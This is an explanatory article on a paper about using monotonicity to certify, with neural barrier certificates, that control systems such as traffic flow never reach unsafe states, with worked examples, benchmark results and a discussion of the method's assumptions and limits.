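In physical systems, the direction of an effect is often known. For example, having more cars on a simple road now never leads to fewer cars a moment later. A system is monotone in this sense if raising any part of its current state, or any outside input, never lowers any part of its next state.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use monotonicity to prove that a system never enters an unsafe state. In one version of the problem, the proof must hold for every allowed disturbance. In the other, the method must also find a controller that keeps the system safe. The method needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any state and input, not the system's equations.

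The proof takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. Without disturbances, it must meet three conditions, for thresholds γ ≤ δ < η and a chosen number of steps K:

1. From any permitted starting state, B is at most γ for the first K states.
2. B is at least η at every unsafe state.
3. If B is at most δ for K states in a row, it is at most δ at the next one.

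The first condition ensures that B starts low, and the third ensures that it stays low. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state, because the second condition requires B to be higher there.

Nobody can check these conditions at infinitely many states, so the method divides the state space into boxes. If both B and the system are monotone, checking the corners of each box is enough, for the same reason as in the two-corner bound. B takes its highest values in a starting box at the top corner and its lowest values in an unsafe box at the bottom corner. For the third condition, the program tests the "if" part at a box's bottom corner and the "then" part at its top corner. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) had already described a one-step version of this check.

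Alavi and colleagues prove that if raising any part of an unsafe state always leaves it unsafe, then a monotone certificate B exists exactly when the system is safe. Under that assumption, requiring B to be monotone excludes no safe system. Traffic congestion fits the assumption, but a room that must be neither too hot nor too cold doesn't, because warming a room that is too cold can make it safe.

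### Checking two road segments

Alavi and colleagues give a small example in which cars flow from one road segment into a second and then leave. The density of cars on each segment can range from 0 to 50. Both densities start between 0 and 10, and the system is unsafe if either exceeds 40. Four boxes cover everything, with one for the starting states, one for all states up to (40, 40), and two for the unsafe region.

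Start with K = 1. From (40, 40), the first segment receives 8.3 units of traffic per unit of time but can pass on only 4.88, because the second is crowded. The second segment sends out 9.82. Each step lasts 0.5, so the next state is

(40 + 0.5 × (8.3 − 4.88), 40 + 0.5 × (4.88 − 9.82)) ≈ (41.7, 37.5).

No monotone certificate can pass this check. The box's bottom corner, (0, 0), is a starting state, so B is low there, and the check then requires B to be low at (41.7, 37.5) too. But B must be at least η at (40, 0), a corner of an unsafe box. Since (41.7, 37.5) is higher in both densities, monotonicity requires B to be at least η there as well.

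With K = 100, the check succeeds on the same boxes. A simple certificate suffices, with B equal to the larger of the two densities, γ = 18, δ = 30 and η = 40.

| Corner | What the simulation gives | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | B rises from 10 towards 17.7 | At most 18 for 100 states: met |
| (40, 0) and (0, 40) | B = 40 | At least 40: met |
| (0, 0) | B never exceeds 17.7 | The "if" part is true, so the next row matters |
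| (40, 40) | B is about 21 after 100 steps | At most 30: met |

Starting from (40, 40), the first density rises to about 46 before it falls. This doesn't matter, because the third condition concerns only the state after 100 steps, and no permitted journey starts at (40, 40).

Alavi and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units for this example, and the method verified safety in 0.05 seconds. With K = 1, they had to divide the road's two-dimensional state space into 103,000 boxes before the check succeeded.

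### The network and its limits

For larger systems, the certificate is a max-monotone network. One branch computes the largest state variable, and each of the others computes the largest of several weighted sums of the state variables, with non-negative weights. A small monotone network then transforms each branch's number, and the network outputs the smallest result. Suppose two densities are 30 and 20, and a second branch uses the sums 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 and 0.2 × 30 + 20 = 26. The first branch gives 30 and the second gives 26, so if the small networks leave these unchanged, the output is 26. Raising either density can't lower any of these numbers.

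Training penalizes every failed corner check. A total penalty of zero proves safety. If the total is not zero, the result is inconclusive, and the program can shrink or split the boxes and try again. The table shows some of the largest systems the program certified on a laptop, with times averaged over ten runs.

| System | Variables | Simulator samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
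| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

Every sample count in the paper's main results equals the number of variables plus 3K + 1. The number of samples therefore grows linearly with the number of variables, while a grid that only halves each variable's range would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes for the road. Two rival methods failed on all these systems. One ran for 12 hours without success, and the other ran out of memory. Neither uses monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows how much that assumption helps. On two of the systems, ordinary non-negative networks and the older min-max design also did not succeed within 12 hours.

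The benchmarks are easier than their number of variables suggests. In the road benchmark, inflow is at most 7.5, and a segment with a density of 9.9 sends out exactly 7.5. If every segment starts at or below 9.9, monotonicity keeps them all there. The benchmark starts them at 5 or less, so this proves safety for any length of road. The oscillators are just as easy, because a controller can always push them all down as hard as allowed. The method finds its proofs without the equations, which a person would need, but these benchmarks don't show how well it works when the safety margin is small.

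### A bias and a premise

Alavi and colleagues assume that the system is monotone, and their method doesn't check this. If the assumption is false, the corner checks can all succeed for an unsafe system. The road benchmark has no forks. Forks can break monotonicity because a queue for one exit can hold up cars heading for the other, so more traffic in one place means less in another. The oscillator model is guaranteed to be monotone only if the time step multiplied by the coupling strength is at most 1. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* instead proves monotonicity for a trained network whose weights are known.

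Cooper and colleagues risk less because they use monotonicity only as a bias in the design. If it doesn't help, the developer loses some summary quality and can measure the loss. But they can't use the proof method either. They note that checking extreme points is enough in monotone systems. That shortcut fails for their model because attention and normalization can reverse the order.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) shows how a system that isn't monotone can sometimes still be proved safe, by splitting it into parts that are. Suppose a system tracks rabbits and foxes. More rabbits lead to more foxes, but more foxes lead to fewer rabbits, so the whole system isn't monotone. The rabbit part becomes monotone if its input is the negative of the number of foxes. The method finds a certificate for each part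 and checks a condition on how the parts are connected. If the condition holds, the sum of the certificates proves that the whole system is safe.

This trick requires that the direction of each variable's effect on each other variable never change. Foxes, for example, always reduce the number of rabbits. But the word "severe" strengthens a warning in "the side effects are severe" and weakens it in "the side effects are not severe", so no fixed minus sign can account for its effect.
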